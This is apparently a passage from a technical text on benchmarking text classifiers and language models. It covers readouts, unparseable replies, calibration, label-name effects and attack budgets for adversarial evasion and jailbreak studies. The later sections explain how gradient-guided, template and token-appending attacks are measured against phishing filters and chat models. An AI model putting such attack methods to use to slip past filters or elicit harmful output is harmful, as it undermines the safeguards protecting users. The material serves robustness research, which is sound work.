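Experiments show similar disagreements. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* compared readouts of one language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on synthetic support tickets that had to be escalated or held. Length-corrected likelihood was right 78.9% of the time and parsed text 93.0%. A likelihood readout using only the first token scored 80.0%, so the length correction made little difference here. Swapping the names of the two options while leaving the definitions in place reversed the ranking, with likelihood scoring 83.5% and parsed text 79.3%.

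Asking a model to state probabilities can also make its answers less useful. Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, had ChatGPT 4o-mini rate 96,800 journal articles on a four-point scale. They compared its ratings with the average quality score of the department that had submitted each article, because the scores of individual articles no longer exist. The correlation fell substantially when the model wrote a percentage for each possible score, but rose slightly when they weighted the scores by the model's token probabilities instead.

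The token-probability method depends on which probabilities the vendor makes available. Thelwall and Yang could get them for only the five most likely tokens at each position, which is enough for a four-point scale but not for 150 labels. They also warn that the first token may begin a preliminary comment instead of the answer.

### Replies without a usable label

A label layer always returns one of its labels, but a language model may return broken formatting, a label that isn't on the list, or a refusal. The harness needs a rule for scoring these responses.

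Suppose an encoder labels 85 of 100 emails correctly. A language model gives 80 readable replies, 72 of them correct, and 20 unreadable ones. On a second attempt, 15 of those 20 become readable, and 9 of those 15 are correct.

| Rule for unreadable replies | Language model | Encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 72/100 = 72% | 85% |
| Exclude | 72/80 = 90% | 85% |
| Retry once, then count as wrong | 81/100 = 81% | 85% |

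The language model scores higher only if the harness excludes the unreadable replies, but then the two models are scored on different emails. If the encoder got 74 of the 80 remaining emails right, its score on them would be 92.5%, again higher than the language model's. Retrying keeps all the emails but gives the language model 20 extra calls. The retries may also change nothing if the model always picks its most likely token, because the same prompt will then normally produce the same reply.

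The parsing rule had a large effect on Rafe and Das's results. They asked Qwen3.6-27B to choose among 150 possible intents for requests to a virtual assistant. In 160 of 600 replies, it wrote the option's key followed by its description. The strict parser, which accepted only the key, gave an accuracy of 68.3%. A lenient parser that also accepted the longer form gave 90.7%, close to the 91.2% from key likelihoods. Excluding the 160 replies would have given about 93%. Jev scored 91.3% on the same requests, so which model is ahead depends on the rule.

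Rafe and Das kept the strict parser for every model and scored an unreadable reply as a uniform distribution over the options. This gives slightly higher scores than counting it as wrong. On an emotion task with six options, Mistral-Small-24B gave readable replies to only 116 of 498 items but was credited with about 121 correct answers. Some of the unreadable replies must have counted as correct, presumably because one option still has to be chosen when all are equally probable.

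Outright refusals can distort a table in the other direction. The English version of Laya, an open typed decision model, rejected all the requests with 150 options because the list was too long for it, and Rafe and Das recorded its result as missing. The multilingual version accepted the same list and scored 0.5%. Averaging only the available scores would therefore lower the multilingual version's average but leave the English version's unchanged.

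The right parsing rule depends on what is being tested. A lenient parser is reasonable for testing whether a model can tell the labels apart. The score for a complete mail filter also includes what the filter does after parsing. If it delivers every email that gets no readable reply, an unreadable reply to a phishing email is a miss, while an unreadable reply to a legitimate email does no harm.

### Decision models, language models and trained classifiers on the same items

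Rafe and Das's benchmark tests eight typed decision models, four language models and several traditional classifiers. Its tasks include synthetic business workflows, CLINC-150's assistant requests, Banking77's banking queries, and emotions in social-media posts. Rafe and Das saved the requests before the first run, and gave the decision models and language models the same input, question and option texts in the same order. They trained the traditional classifiers on each dataset's own labels, then tested them on the same items.

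The table shows accuracy in percent for some of the models. The regression is logistic and uses sentence vectors from BGE-small, a compact pretrained encoder.

| Model | Workflows | CLINC-150 | Emotion, hashtag labels | GoEmotions | Banking77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 73.2 | 91.3 | 50.4 | 60.4 | 82.1 |
| decider-2b (decision model) | 58.8 | 86.0 | 80.3 | 61.8 | 82.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B, stated probabilities | 74.1 | 94.2 | 47.4 | 57.3 | 82.1 |
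| Gemma-4-31B, key likelihoods | 74.2 | 94.0 | 47.4 | 57.1 | 81.8 |
| Regression trained on each task | 70.2 | 94.8 | 67.5 | 67.7 | 93.7 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large trained on each task | 79.3 | 95.3 | 93.8 | 75.6 | 95.0 |

The choice of readout barely affected Gemma-4-31B's accuracy, because the model's replies were almost always readable and both readouts gave the same option for nearly every item. This was not true of Qwen3.6-27B, so it can't be assumed of other language models.

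The regression scored 67.7% on GoEmotions and 93.7% on Banking77, 10 to 12 points higher than Gemma-4-31B, even though the regression used a much smaller network. This advantage comes from having the task's labels, and it varies between datasets. On CLINC-150, Gemma-4-31B used no labels from the task and was statistically indistinguishable from the fine-tuned DeBERTa.

The workflow scores are harder to interpret because the reference labels came from another model, with about four billion parameters. According to the dataset's developers, a new answer from that model agreed with a consensus of its other answers 73.5% of the time. DeBERTa's 79.3% therefore means it learned to reproduce that model's judgements, but we don't know how often those were right.

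Two decision models scored far higher than Jev on the emotion test, evidently because they had learned how one collection assigned its labels. Decider-2b scored 80.3%, and this-that-model-1.0, which its developers adapted from decider-2b, scored 80.5%. Jev scored 50.4%. Decider-2b's training data included the training portion of the same collection, where the labels came from the hashtags people had put on their posts. Removing the test posts that also occurred in the training portion left its score at 80.3%, so memorised posts do not explain it. On GoEmotions, whose comments and human labels neither model had seen, the two scored 61.8% and 61.2%, and Jev scored 60.4%. Without this second dataset, a harness that sent identical requests could not have revealed that the advantage came from learning the first collection's labelling.

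One remaining difference was that the decision models received five workflow questions about an item in one request, while the language models received each question separately. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) found that asking two questions together changed 11.7% to 22.4% of yes-or-no answers from Tev1-0.8B, but only 0.1% to 0.2% from the larger Tev1-4B. Rafe and Das tested neither model, so the size of the effect in their benchmark is unknown.

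### Calibration and rounded probabilities

Two readouts can produce the same labels and very different probabilities. The usual measure of this difference is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The harness sorts the answers into groups, or bins, by the probability of the chosen label. In each bin *b*, it compares the average probability c̄ with the share of correct answers ā, and then weights the gaps by the number of answers:

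ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) |c̄_b − ā_b|.

Suppose a filter is on average 95% confident about 60 emails and gets 51 of them right, or 85%. It is on average 70% confident about another 40 and gets 30 right, or 75%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

On the workflow decisions, Gemma-4-31B had an ECE of 0.106 with stated probabilities and 0.244 with key likelihoods, although its accuracy was practically the same. The key likelihoods were too extreme, giving the chosen option a probability of at least 0.999 in 78% of decisions. Delaunay found the opposite for an eight-billion-parameter Gemma on sentence pairs whose shared words are misleading, where the ECE was 0.144 for the probability of a single answer token and 0.378 for probabilities written in a structured reply. Neither readout is better calibrated in general.

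A classifier can have a low ECE and still be inaccurate. On CLINC-150, the multilingual Laya had an accuracy of 0.5% and an ECE of 0.031, about the same as Jev's 0.032. It was well calibrated because it gave low probabilities to answers that were almost always wrong.

Temperature also affects the comparison. The decision model Kev-9B ships with a temperature of 2.30, which spreads probability more evenly over the options. With 150 options, this raised its expected calibration error from 0.051 to 0.377. A comparison can use each model as shipped to measure what a customer gets, or fit a temperature for every model on the same labelled examples to measure how much of the error a simple correction removes. The examples used for fitting should count toward the label budget.

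Some interfaces also return a "confidence" value, which is easily mistaken for the probability of being right. Delaunay found that open decision models below ten billion parameters compute it as 1 − H(p)/ln K, where H is the entropy −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ and K is the number of options. This measures how concentrated the probabilities are, so two options with probabilities of 0.92 and 0.08 give a value of 0.60. If an encoder gave the same probabilities, entering its 0.92 and the decision model's 0.60 in the same ECE calculation would create a false difference in calibration.

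Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals, which is harmless for many purposes but can break methods that need small probabilities. Suppose the unrounded values are 0.996 for phishing and 0.004 for legitimate. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 means taking the square root of each value and rescaling, which gives 0.94 and 0.06. Rounding first turns the values into 1.00 and 0.00, and no change of temperature can then recover the lost probability. The loss can be larger with many labels, since 100 labels with a probability of 0.004 each would all round to zero, losing 40% of the total.

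A zero also causes problems in scores and corrections that use logarithms or division. Log loss, the average of −ln p for the correct label, becomes infinite if any correct label has a probability of zero. One correction for a model's general preference for a label divides its probabilities by those it returns for an empty input. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* reports that this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 78.9% to 86.3% on the support tickets. The correction is undefined if a probability in the denominator has been rounded to zero. TextFooler, which relies on confidence scores, would miss changes in confidence too small to alter the second decimal.

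The usual fix for probabilities rounded to zero is to replace them with a small floor value, but the choice of floor affects the log loss. If the correct label's probability is rounded to zero on 1% of the items, those items add 0.053 to the average log loss with a floor of 0.005 and 0.092 with a floor of 0.0001. The floor should be the same for all models, and it's worth checking whether a different floor would change their ranking.

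Rounding has much less effect on a rule that accepts only high-probability answers. When Rafe and Das rounded the key likelihoods of Qwen3.6-27B to two decimals, the rule could still accept 42% of the workflow decisions with an error rate of at most 5%.

### When label names override definitions

Callers who define their options may expect the model to follow the definitions. For instance, including the security team's phishing exercises in the definition of "legitimate" helps only if the definition affects the model's answer.

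*Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* tested this with three versions of Laya and another open decision model, VON. On three public classification tasks, one Laya version scored 84.9% with label names and definitions and 85.6% with names alone. It could use the definitions, since it scored 79.7% when the names were replaced with A and B. But when each name contradicted its definition, its accuracy fell to 13.6%, which means it mostly followed the names.

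For the synthetic support tickets, the escalation rule appeared only in the definitions. The same Laya version scored 74.2% when the options had meaningful names and 89.3% when they were called A and B.

VON's score on the public tasks was the same, 85.1%, whether the names were correct, arbitrary or contradictory, because its code passes only the definitions to the network and uses the names to report the answer. Laya's code puts the name in front of each definition. When the researchers removed the names from Laya's input, its answers stopped depending on them. When they added names to VON's input, its accuracy with contradictory names fell to 22.8%. They did not change either model's weights. This is strong evidence against the explanation in *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, which attributed the effect in Jev to its constrained output.

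VON's design also has a drawback. Without definitions, it scored 51.0% on the public tasks, because the names could not help it. Removing the names from Laya likewise lowered its ordinary accuracy on these tasks from 84.9% to 80.7%.

The study did not test Jev, but Rafe and Das did. They swapped the names "yes" and "no" between the two answer definitions. This changed 50.5% of Jev's answers to yes-or-no workflow questions, compared with 1.3% when they repeated the request unchanged. With digits or random strings as names, at most 2.8% changed.

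However, a model doesn't always depend on the names when they are in its input. The inputs to Kev-9B and decider-2b also have a name before each definition, but the swap changed at most 6.5% of their workflow answers. The share was 34 percentage points higher for the untuned network from which Kev-9B was built than for Kev-9B itself, so training can evidently make a model rely on the definitions.

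Anyone can check whether option names affect a model's answers by asking the same question twice, with different names but the same definitions, and comparing the probabilities. A model that passes this check may still misread the question. Putting "Is it false that" before a yes-or-no question should reverse the answer, but VON failed to reverse it so often that its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 26.3%.

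### Is an identical prompt neutral?

Giving every model the same prompt, as many comparisons do, does not ensure equal treatment. Two models can receive the same prompt as different input, and even identical input can suit one model better than the other.

Laya is an extreme case. Its English version's accuracy on CLINC-150 fell from 85.2% with 20 options to 2.0% with 50, because the 50 option texts needed 302 tokens and the model had room for 192. Its software cut every option down to its key, so the network never received the descriptions, even though the request was the same for all the models.

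Small formatting choices can also affect accuracy. This-that-model-1.0 has no separate field for option descriptions, so Rafe and Das joined each key to its description with a colon. When they supplied the description alone, the model's accuracy on CLINC-150 rose by 6.8 points to 93.2%, and it no longer trailed Jev significantly. The same change lowered its accuracy on the workflow tasks by 1.1 points. Rafe and Das chose the original format before seeing any results and kept it in their main tables, which avoids picking whichever version looks better afterwards. Tev1-4B's ten-point lead over its backbone also nearly vanished when each model had a suitable format.

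The alternative is to give each model its best format, which is not necessarily its developer's own. Rafe and Das compared their Banking77 results with a public leaderboard that uses each model's native prompt. The two sets of scores for Jev and Kev-9B agreed to within about a point of macro F1, but decider-2b scored 72.8 on the leaderboard and 81.0 in their harness. They suspect the formatting caused the difference, but the leaderboard does not publish the individual answers that could confirm this.

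Finding the best format therefore requires a search, with the same tuning effort and label budget for each model. The result measures what each model can do after a stated amount of adaptation. Giving every model an identical prompt measures how well each handles that request, but can't show that one model is better at the task in general. This test is useful to a company that wants to replace the model behind a fixed set of questions.

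A fine-tuned encoder complicates the choice further, because it has no instructions to vary and its training adapts it to the format of its examples. Giving the encoder and a prompted language model the same text holds the wording constant, but only the encoder has been adapted to the format.

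## Attack budgets counted in edits, queries and computation

Nearly any text classifier will make mistakes if the attacker may rewrite enough of the email or try enough versions of it. A score under attack is therefore hard to interpret without the attack budget, the limit on what the attacker may use. Researchers count this budget in edits to the text, queries to the model, computation or money. If two classifiers are tested with the same budget in one of these units, their budgets in the others usually differ.

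### Edits

An edit budget limits how far the attacked text may differ from the original, mainly to keep the right answer the same.

*Adversarial Evasion Attack Efficiency against Large Language Models* (Vitorino, Maia and Praça, 2024) measures both edits and queries for three types of attack. Despite its title, the target models were small pretrained ones (BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT, ALBERT and XLNet), each fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The table gives the range across the five models.

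| Type of attack | Reviews misclassified | Average words changed | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement words suggested by another language model | 80–100% | 2.4–3.1 | 85–135 |
| Typing errors | 50–90% | 1.6–1.8 | 339–381 |
| Replacement words from a fixed list | 10–40% | 1.1–1.2 | 2.1–2.3 |

Typing errors changed fewer words than the suggested replacements but needed about three times as many queries. A limit of two words per review would therefore tend to favour typing errors, while a limit of 150 queries would favour the replacements. The ranking of the models also depends on the attack. With typing errors, BERT misclassified 50% of reviews and ALBERT 80%, but with suggested replacements, BERT misclassified 100% and ALBERT 90%. All the percentages are multiples of ten, so the number of reviews may have been small.

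The number of words changed does not measure how much each change matters. Replacing "suspended" with "paused" counts as one edit, and so does replacing it with "praised" or changing a single letter. A limit on edits therefore cannot replace the minimum similarity of meaning that Jin and colleagues require.

Other attacks leave the original text unchanged and add tokens, often at the end. The email still asks for the password, so the right label is unlikely to change, although a reader may wonder about the odd words below the signature. A limit on replaced words does not restrict such an attack, and there is no rule for converting between three replaced words and ten added tokens.

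For long documents, researchers sometimes limit the share of words changed. A 25% limit allows two changes in the 11-word email about the suspended mailbox and 500 in a 2,000-word web page. Mak, Gniewkowski and colleagues altered letters in 5%, 25% or 50% of the words on 218 web pages, leaving the markup and scripts intact (*An Empirical Assessment of LLM-Based Approaches to Malicious Webpage Detection*, 2025). They report results only for 25%. On average, their five language models then caught 49% of malicious pages, up from 44%, but recognised only 67% of harmless ones, down from 80%. The edits mostly caused false alarms, so a large edit budget doesn't guarantee a strong attack. To limit cost, they also cut each input at 20,000 tokens, so any edits beyond that point would have counted towards the budget without reaching the model.

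In computer vision, researchers usually limit how much an attacker may alter an image's pixels. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which describes a toolbox for testing language models under attack, argues that language models have no natural equivalent because a realistic attacker controls almost the whole input. Phishing attackers have this control too, since they write the entire email. An edit budget still helps keep labels valid in an experiment, but it gives little information about what limits a real attacker.

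### Why ten tokens are not the same for every model

A budget of ten added tokens can allow more text for one model than for another, because models may use different tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. One tokeniser may treat "password" as a single token, while another splits it into "pass" and "word".

The number of available tokens also differs. An attacker can choose among 30,000¹⁰ ten-token sequences with a vocabulary of 30,000, and 5¹⁰ (almost ten million) times as many with a vocabulary of 150,000. A word-count model may ignore most of these sequences because they fall outside its vocabulary.

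Some of the sequences don't correspond to any text that an attacker could send. Suppose a search finds that the token "pass" followed by the token "word" fools the model. The attacker can only send text, and a tokeniser that has a single token for "password" will turn the text into that token. Such merges can also happen where the added text meets the email or the surrounding prompt, and *AdversariaLLM* reports that earlier tools missed them. In 3,000 runs of a gradient-guided attack, checking the whole input caught 2% more impossible sequences than the existing checks, and this affected 94% of the runs. Together with other corrections to token handling, the new check raised the attack's success rate by up to 28% on some models, with the same model weights, data and algorithm.

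A study can avoid part of this problem by setting the limit in characters or words, which don't depend on the model, and by checking every attack as text. Attackers can then add the same amount of text against every model, but they will still have more useful options against some models than others.

### Queries

A query is one submission to the model and the answer it returns. Query budgets reflect an outside attacker's limits more closely than edit budgets do. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, point out that queries cost money and that many similar inputs may expose the attacker. Vitorino and colleagues suggest that a service could defend itself by watching for similar queries and temporarily blocking them.

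Queries and edits can partly replace each other. Guo and colleagues' attack first swaps words at random until the label changes. It then uses the remaining queries to make the altered text more similar to the original, for example by restoring original words where the label stays wrong. For an attack like this, a larger query budget may reduce the number of edits without changing the success rate.

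Some queries give an attacker more information than others. An attacker who sees a fine-tuned encoder's probabilities can tell whether changing a word lowered the probability from 0.92 to 0.85. If a prompted language model returns only "phishing", the attacker learns nothing until the label flips. Guo and colleagues designed their attack for this harder case. If a test harness allows 500 queries to each model but shows the attacker only one model's probabilities, it may underestimate that model's relative robustness.

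Attacks also need more queries on longer texts. In *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025), a standard attack on the encoder DeBERTa needed about 60 queries on short film reviews and 154 on news items. Another search method needed 467 on the longer Yelp reviews. A limit of 200 queries would therefore be ample for some datasets and restrictive for others.

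These averages cover only successful attacks, which can make a robust model look easier to attack. On the Yelp reviews, the same method succeeded on 98% of texts against DeBERTa but only 69% against a classifier built on the language model T5. The average of 602 queries for T5 excludes the queries made on texts where the attack failed.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a query. At each step, a gradient-guided attack uses the model's derivatives to propose many small candidate changes, then runs the model on them. A thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), counts every candidate as a query, so 500 steps with 512 candidates each make 256,000 queries. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) counts a whole step as one query, although each step tests 128 candidates. Its budget of ten queries would be at least 1,280 if counted as in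 the thesis.

Query counts usually leave out work done on models other than the target. *SEP-Attack* (2026) reports better results than attacks that query the target about ten times as often, but a transfer attack like this does part of its work on substitute models before it queries the target.

### From queries to operations

Computation offers a way to add up these different kinds of work. Most of what a neural network does with a token is to multiply vectors by matrices of weights. A matrix with *m* rows and *n* columns turns a vector of *n* numbers into one of *m* numbers. Each of the *m* results takes *n* multiplications and about *n* additions, which makes 2*mn* operations in total, or two per weight. A network with *N* parameters therefore needs about 2*N* operations per token, and a text of *L* tokens costs

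C ≈ 2NL.

Papers measure computation in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. At two operations per parameter per token, an encoder with 125 million parameters needs 2 × 125,000,000 × 100 = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ operations to process an email of 100 tokens. A language model with 8 billion parameters needs 2 × 8,000,000,000 × 100 = 1.6 × 10¹², which is 64 times as many. A thousand queries to the encoder therefore take as much computation as about 16 queries to the language model.

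The formula is approximate. It leaves out the comparisons between tokens in the attention layers, which add little computation for a short email but grow with the square of its length. It also counts the parameters in the table that converts tokens into vectors, although looking up a row requires no multiplication. That table holds about 39 million of the roughly 125 million parameters in the encoder RoBERTa-base, so the true figure is nearer 1.7 × 10¹⁰.

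The comparison is also based on both models processing 100 tokens, which holds for a language model with a label layer but not for a prompted one. With 300 tokens of instructions and a 20-token reply, a prompted model processes 420 tokens and needs 6.7 × 10¹² operations, about 270 times as many as the encoder. If the software stores and reuses the intermediate results for the instructions, the prompted model needs about 1.9 × 10¹² operations.

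Attacks that use derivatives need a backward pass through the network, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. The computation per step varies widely between attacks. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) measured five types of attack on the same 8-billion-parameter model and found that one step took between 9.7 × 10¹³ and 1.6 × 10¹⁵ operations. Generating one 256-token answer took 3.8 × 10¹² operations. Giving two attacks the same number of steps can therefore give one of them 16 times as much computation.

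*AdversariaLLM* records queries, elapsed time and operations separately for this reason. It also separates the resources used to find an attack from those used to repeatedly sample the model's answers to it, because some attacks search very little and rely on many random answers.

### Attack strength as a share of pretraining

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, used operation counts to study whether larger models are harder to attack. They tested ten Pythia models, which have 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters as classifiers, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They added a label layer to each model and fine-tuned it on 20,000 examples per task. Because all the classifiers had the same kind of readout and the same number of labels, the effect of size is much easier to isolate than in a comparison between an encoder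 and a chatbot.

There were six classification tasks:

- deciding whether an email is spam
- deciding whether a film review is positive
- choosing the more helpful of two conversations
- choosing the more harmless of two conversations
- checking whether two passwords match
- choosing the longer of two words.

The Qwen models did only the first four. The attacks added 10 or 25 tokens, chosen at random, using gradients, or by a gradient-free search. Howe and colleagues measured the attack success rate only on texts that the model had labelled correctly before the attack.

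Larger models resisted attack better on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the gradient-guided attack succeeded almost always against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no apparent difference on the word-length task. Larger Qwen models seemed to resist attack better on film reviews and harmlessness but not on spam. Success rates can be compared only within a task, because the attack ran for ten steps on some tasks and two on others to avoid rates near 0% or 100%.

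Howe and colleagues then examined how success grows with computation. In raw operations, they found that larger models were always more expensive to attack, because every attack has to run the model. To make the comparison fairer, they divided the operations spent on the attack by those spent on pretraining the model. Training costs about 6*N* operations per token, including the backward pass. If an attack takes *k* steps, and each step costs *a* × *N* × *L* operations for some constant *a*, its share of pretraining on *D* tokens is

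(k × a × N × L) / (6 × N × D) = (k × a × L) / (6D).

The model's size *N* cancels out of this measure. Every Pythia model was pretrained on the same 300 billion tokens, so for texts of equal length the measure is proportional to the number of steps. The finding that larger Pythia models usually need a larger share of pretraining therefore means that they usually need more steps.

The measure is less reliable for Qwen2.5 because its developers haven't published how many tokens each model was trained on. Howe and colleagues estimated 18 trillion for the smallest model and 10.5 trillion for the others. Under these estimates, each attack step counts 1.7 times as much against a larger model as against the smallest. Qwen models of different sizes needed similar numbers of attack steps.

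The study also measured how much more computation an attacker needs as the defender uses more. The defence was adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model, adds the attacked texts to the training data and trains again. Five rounds cut the attack's success rate on several tasks from over 90% to below 20%. Howe and colleagues then plotted the computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the computation used for adversarial training, on logarithmic axes. A slope of 1 would mean that the attacker has to double their computation whenever the defender does. The slopes were below 1 at every model size. With a hypothetical slope of 0.5, a defender who uses four times as much computation forces the attacker to use only twice as much.

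The slope compares how fast each side's computation grows, not how much each side uses in total. The defender trains the model once, while the attacker's figure covers a single text and the attacker must repeat that computation for every new email. Howe and colleagues also found that the curves shift in the defender's favour as models grow, and they suggest that defence could eventually have the advantage. That suggestion extrapolates beyond the model sizes they tested, and the slopes were worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

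They disclose a bug that sometimes undercounted operations when an evaluation ran on several graphics processors (GPUs). It affected only the 11.6-billion-parameter model. For the spam results, they rescaled that model's counts so that each step used the same share of pretraining computation as for the other sizes. The formula justifies this correction, but the position of that model's curve on the computation axis is now assumed rather than measured. The number of steps, which the bug did not affect, would have been a safer axis.

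### Risk as a function of computation

Ehghaghi and colleagues developed a general method for comparing attacks by their operation counts. They studied jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to comply with a harmful request it should refuse. The same calculations can apply to classifiers, with a wrong label replacing harmful compliance.

A risk-compute curve shows the share of attacks that have succeeded (the risk) against the average computation used per prompt. Suppose an attacker tries to get four phishing emails past a filter. Each attempt uses one unit of computation, and the attacker stops trying with an email once it gets through. One email gets through on the first attempt, two on the second and one never.

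| Attempts allowed | Emails past the filter | Average computation per email |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 75% | 1.75 |
| 3 | 75% | 2.00 |
| 4 | 75% | 2.25 |

The compute to 50% risk is the average computation at the first budget where at least half the attacks succeed, here 1.75 units. If the success rate never reaches 50%, the value is infinite, which hides differences between attacks that stay below that level. Against one model in the study, an attack in which another language model rewrites the prompt succeeded on 42% of requests and a gradient-guided attack succeeded on 31%, so both have infinite values.

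Ehghaghi and colleagues summarise the whole curve with average efficiency, which they define as the area under the curve divided by the largest average computation. In the example, the area is 0.75, and dividing by 2.25 gives 0.33. The published values don't quite match this definition, because they are in units of risk per trillion operations, which would require dividing by computation a second time. The measure also depends on where the tester stops. With ten attempts allowed and no further success, the 0.33 would become 0.50 for the same filter.

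The study's main result on model size comes from three Qwen2.5 chat models. For a benchmark of 200 harmful requests, the table gives the compute needed to reach 50% risk, in trillions of operations, and the success rate after ten steps.

| Model | Gradient-guided attack: compute | Success | Template attack: compute | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 99% | 8.2 | 99% |
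| 3 billion | 173.7 | 81% | 13.4 | 98% |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 73% | 22.8 | 94% |

A template attack puts the request into one of several prewritten wrappers. The required computation rose 20-fold from the smallest model to the largest for the gradient-guided attack, and 2.8-fold for the template attack. On a second benchmark, the increases were 19.8-fold and 2.7-fold, though some of its requests come from the first. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects well against attacks that need a lot of computation and poorly against those that need little.

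The success rates support that conclusion, but the figures of 20 and 2.8 depend partly on how computation is counted. The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, so each pass through it takes about 15 times as much computation. If the computation per step rose by the same factor, the number of steps would have risen only 1.3-fold.

Ehghaghi and colleagues' template figures include the computation used by a judge, an 8-billion-parameter model that decides whether each reply is harmful. That computation does not depend on the target's size. For the smallest target, ten replies of 320 tokens, the longest average they report, take only about 3 trillion operations, so the judge must account for most of the 8.2 trillion. Including this fixed amount makes the rise with target size look smaller than it is. It also makes the 1.3 a low estimate, because the computation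 for a gradient-guided step then grows less than 15-fold. How much computation the judge uses is unclear, because the stated input lengths imply about 32 trillion operations per step, more than the reported total. An attack on a classifier needs no judge, because the label shows whether the attack worked.

### The case for computation as the common unit

Cryptographers rate a system by the work needed to break it, and Ehghaghi and colleagues want to rate language models the same way. They argue that operation counts don't depend on the hardware, put very different attacks on one scale, and convert into time, energy or money by a fixed factor.

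The count for a given calculation is the same on any machine, but the total depends on which calculations are included. Decisions about whether to count the judge and the stored instructions can change the total several-fold.

Counting operations works as a common scale for different attacks as long as the effort consists of running models. The count leaves out the work of the people who wrote the templates for the template attack. It also doesn't show whether the attacker could have carried out the attack. Gradient-guided attacks, for example, need the target's weights, and nobody outside TypeSafe has Jev's weights.

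The fixed conversion factor is doubtful even on the study's own hardware. Ehghaghi and colleagues report that a run of the gradient-guided attack took 3 to 10 GPU hours, depending on model size. The longest runs thus took about three times as long as the shortest, although the main part of each step requires about 15 times as many operations for the largest Qwen2.5 model as for the smallest. Small models probably leave much of a GPU idle. The researchers list memory, latency and the ability to run work in parallel among the factors their measure may miss.

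All three arguments depend on the assumption that the attacker pays for the target's computation. An attacker who runs a copy of the model on their own machines does pay for it. When the filter is hosted, the defender or the vendor does the computation. An attacker with an account at the mail provider can send test emails to that account and see which ones arrive, without paying for the filter's computation. With a paid service, the attacker pays the vendor's price, usually per token. At a hypothetical price of $0.20 per million tokens, 1,000 queries of 420 tokens each cost about eight cents. For such an attacker, the risk of being blocked will often matter more than the fee.

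Counting the target's operations thus makes a large model look robust because it is large. If attacks on an encoder and an 8-billion-parameter model both succeed after 1,000 queries of 100 tokens, the second counts as 64 times as hard to attack. Equal computation is also not a useful condition when the comparison includes a linear model, which needs only about 200 operations to score an email of 100 different words. An attacker with enough computation for one query to the encoder could query the linear model 125 million times. An attacker who knows the linear model's weights hardly needs to search, since sorting the weights shows which words lower the score most.

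### One result in four units

The choice of unit can reverse a ranking. In an invented example, half the phishing emails get past an encoder within 1,000 queries and past a language model within 200. Each query uses 100 tokens, and the two model sizes are the same as before. The encoder was pretrained on 300 billion tokens and the language model on 15 trillion. The encoder costs $0.0001 per call, and the language model costs $0.20 per million tokens.

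| Unit | Encoder | Language model | Harder to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 1,000 | 200 | Encoder, 5-fold |
| Operations in the target | 2.5 × 10¹³ | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ | Language model, 13-fold |
| Share of pretraining | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Encoder, 250-fold |
| Money | $0.10 | $0.004 | Encoder, 25-fold |

The share of pretraining is the least suitable of these units for comparing different kinds of model. By this measure, a model pretrained on more text looks easier to attack, even if the attacker does the same work. The measure is also undefined for a linear model, which has no pretraining. It causes no problem within the Pythia family, where it is equivalent to counting steps.

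Queries are the most useful main unit for an attacker who can only submit text, provided that both models return the same kind of answer. Computing operations suit an attacker who runs a copy of the model, but the study should count operations in the target model separately from the rest, so that readers can remove the effect of the target's size. Money is the right unit when fees limit the attacker, and the study should then give the prices and their date.

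Results from a single attack budget can mislead, whatever unit the budget is counted in. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared a model before and after adversarial training. The training seemed to reduce the attack success rate much more under a small budget than under a larger one. The larger budget let the search keep twice as many candidates, try twice as many variants of each and run for up to four times as many steps. A study that used only the small budget would have overstated the defence.

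Two curves can also cross, so the result of a study with one budget can depend on which budget it uses. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested a 4-billion-parameter model with and without extra safety training against the attack that rewrites prompts. The attack succeeded less often against the ordinary model when it used little computation, but less often against the safety-trained model when it used more.

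If an attack doesn't plan around its budget, one run at the largest budget is enough to draw the full curve. The tester records the query at which each email's label first changes, which also gives the results for every smaller budget. Emails whose labels never change must stay in the total, or the curve will describe only the easy ones. If the tester also records the tokens, operations and fees up to each change, anyone can redraw the curve in another unit. The edit limit works better as a separate condition, with one curve for up to two changed words and another for up to five, because extra computation can't make an email with too many changes acceptable.

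## The same attack text versus an equally strong attack

An attack can be stronger against one classifier than another even when the attack budget is the same. Researchers can test both classifiers on the same attacked text, or they can give the attacker an equal opportunity to find each classifier's weaknesses.

Suppose a researcher keeps changing the email about the suspended mailbox until an encoder labels it legitimate, then sends the final text to a language model. This is an adaptive attack on the encoder, meaning one designed or optimised against the model under test, and a transferred attack on the language model, meaning one prepared against another model and reused unchanged. If the language model still flags the email, it has withstood a text chosen to exploit the encoder's weaknesses. To make the attack equally strong for both, the researcher would also need to search for changes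 that fool the language model, and the two models would then usually receive different texts.

A mail provider that mostly sees bulk phishing, which isn't written to evade a particular filter, can learn a lot from testing every filter on the same emails. If criminals can try out emails on the provider's own filter, the provider needs to know how well that filter performs when they search for emails that get past it.

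### What the attacker can see

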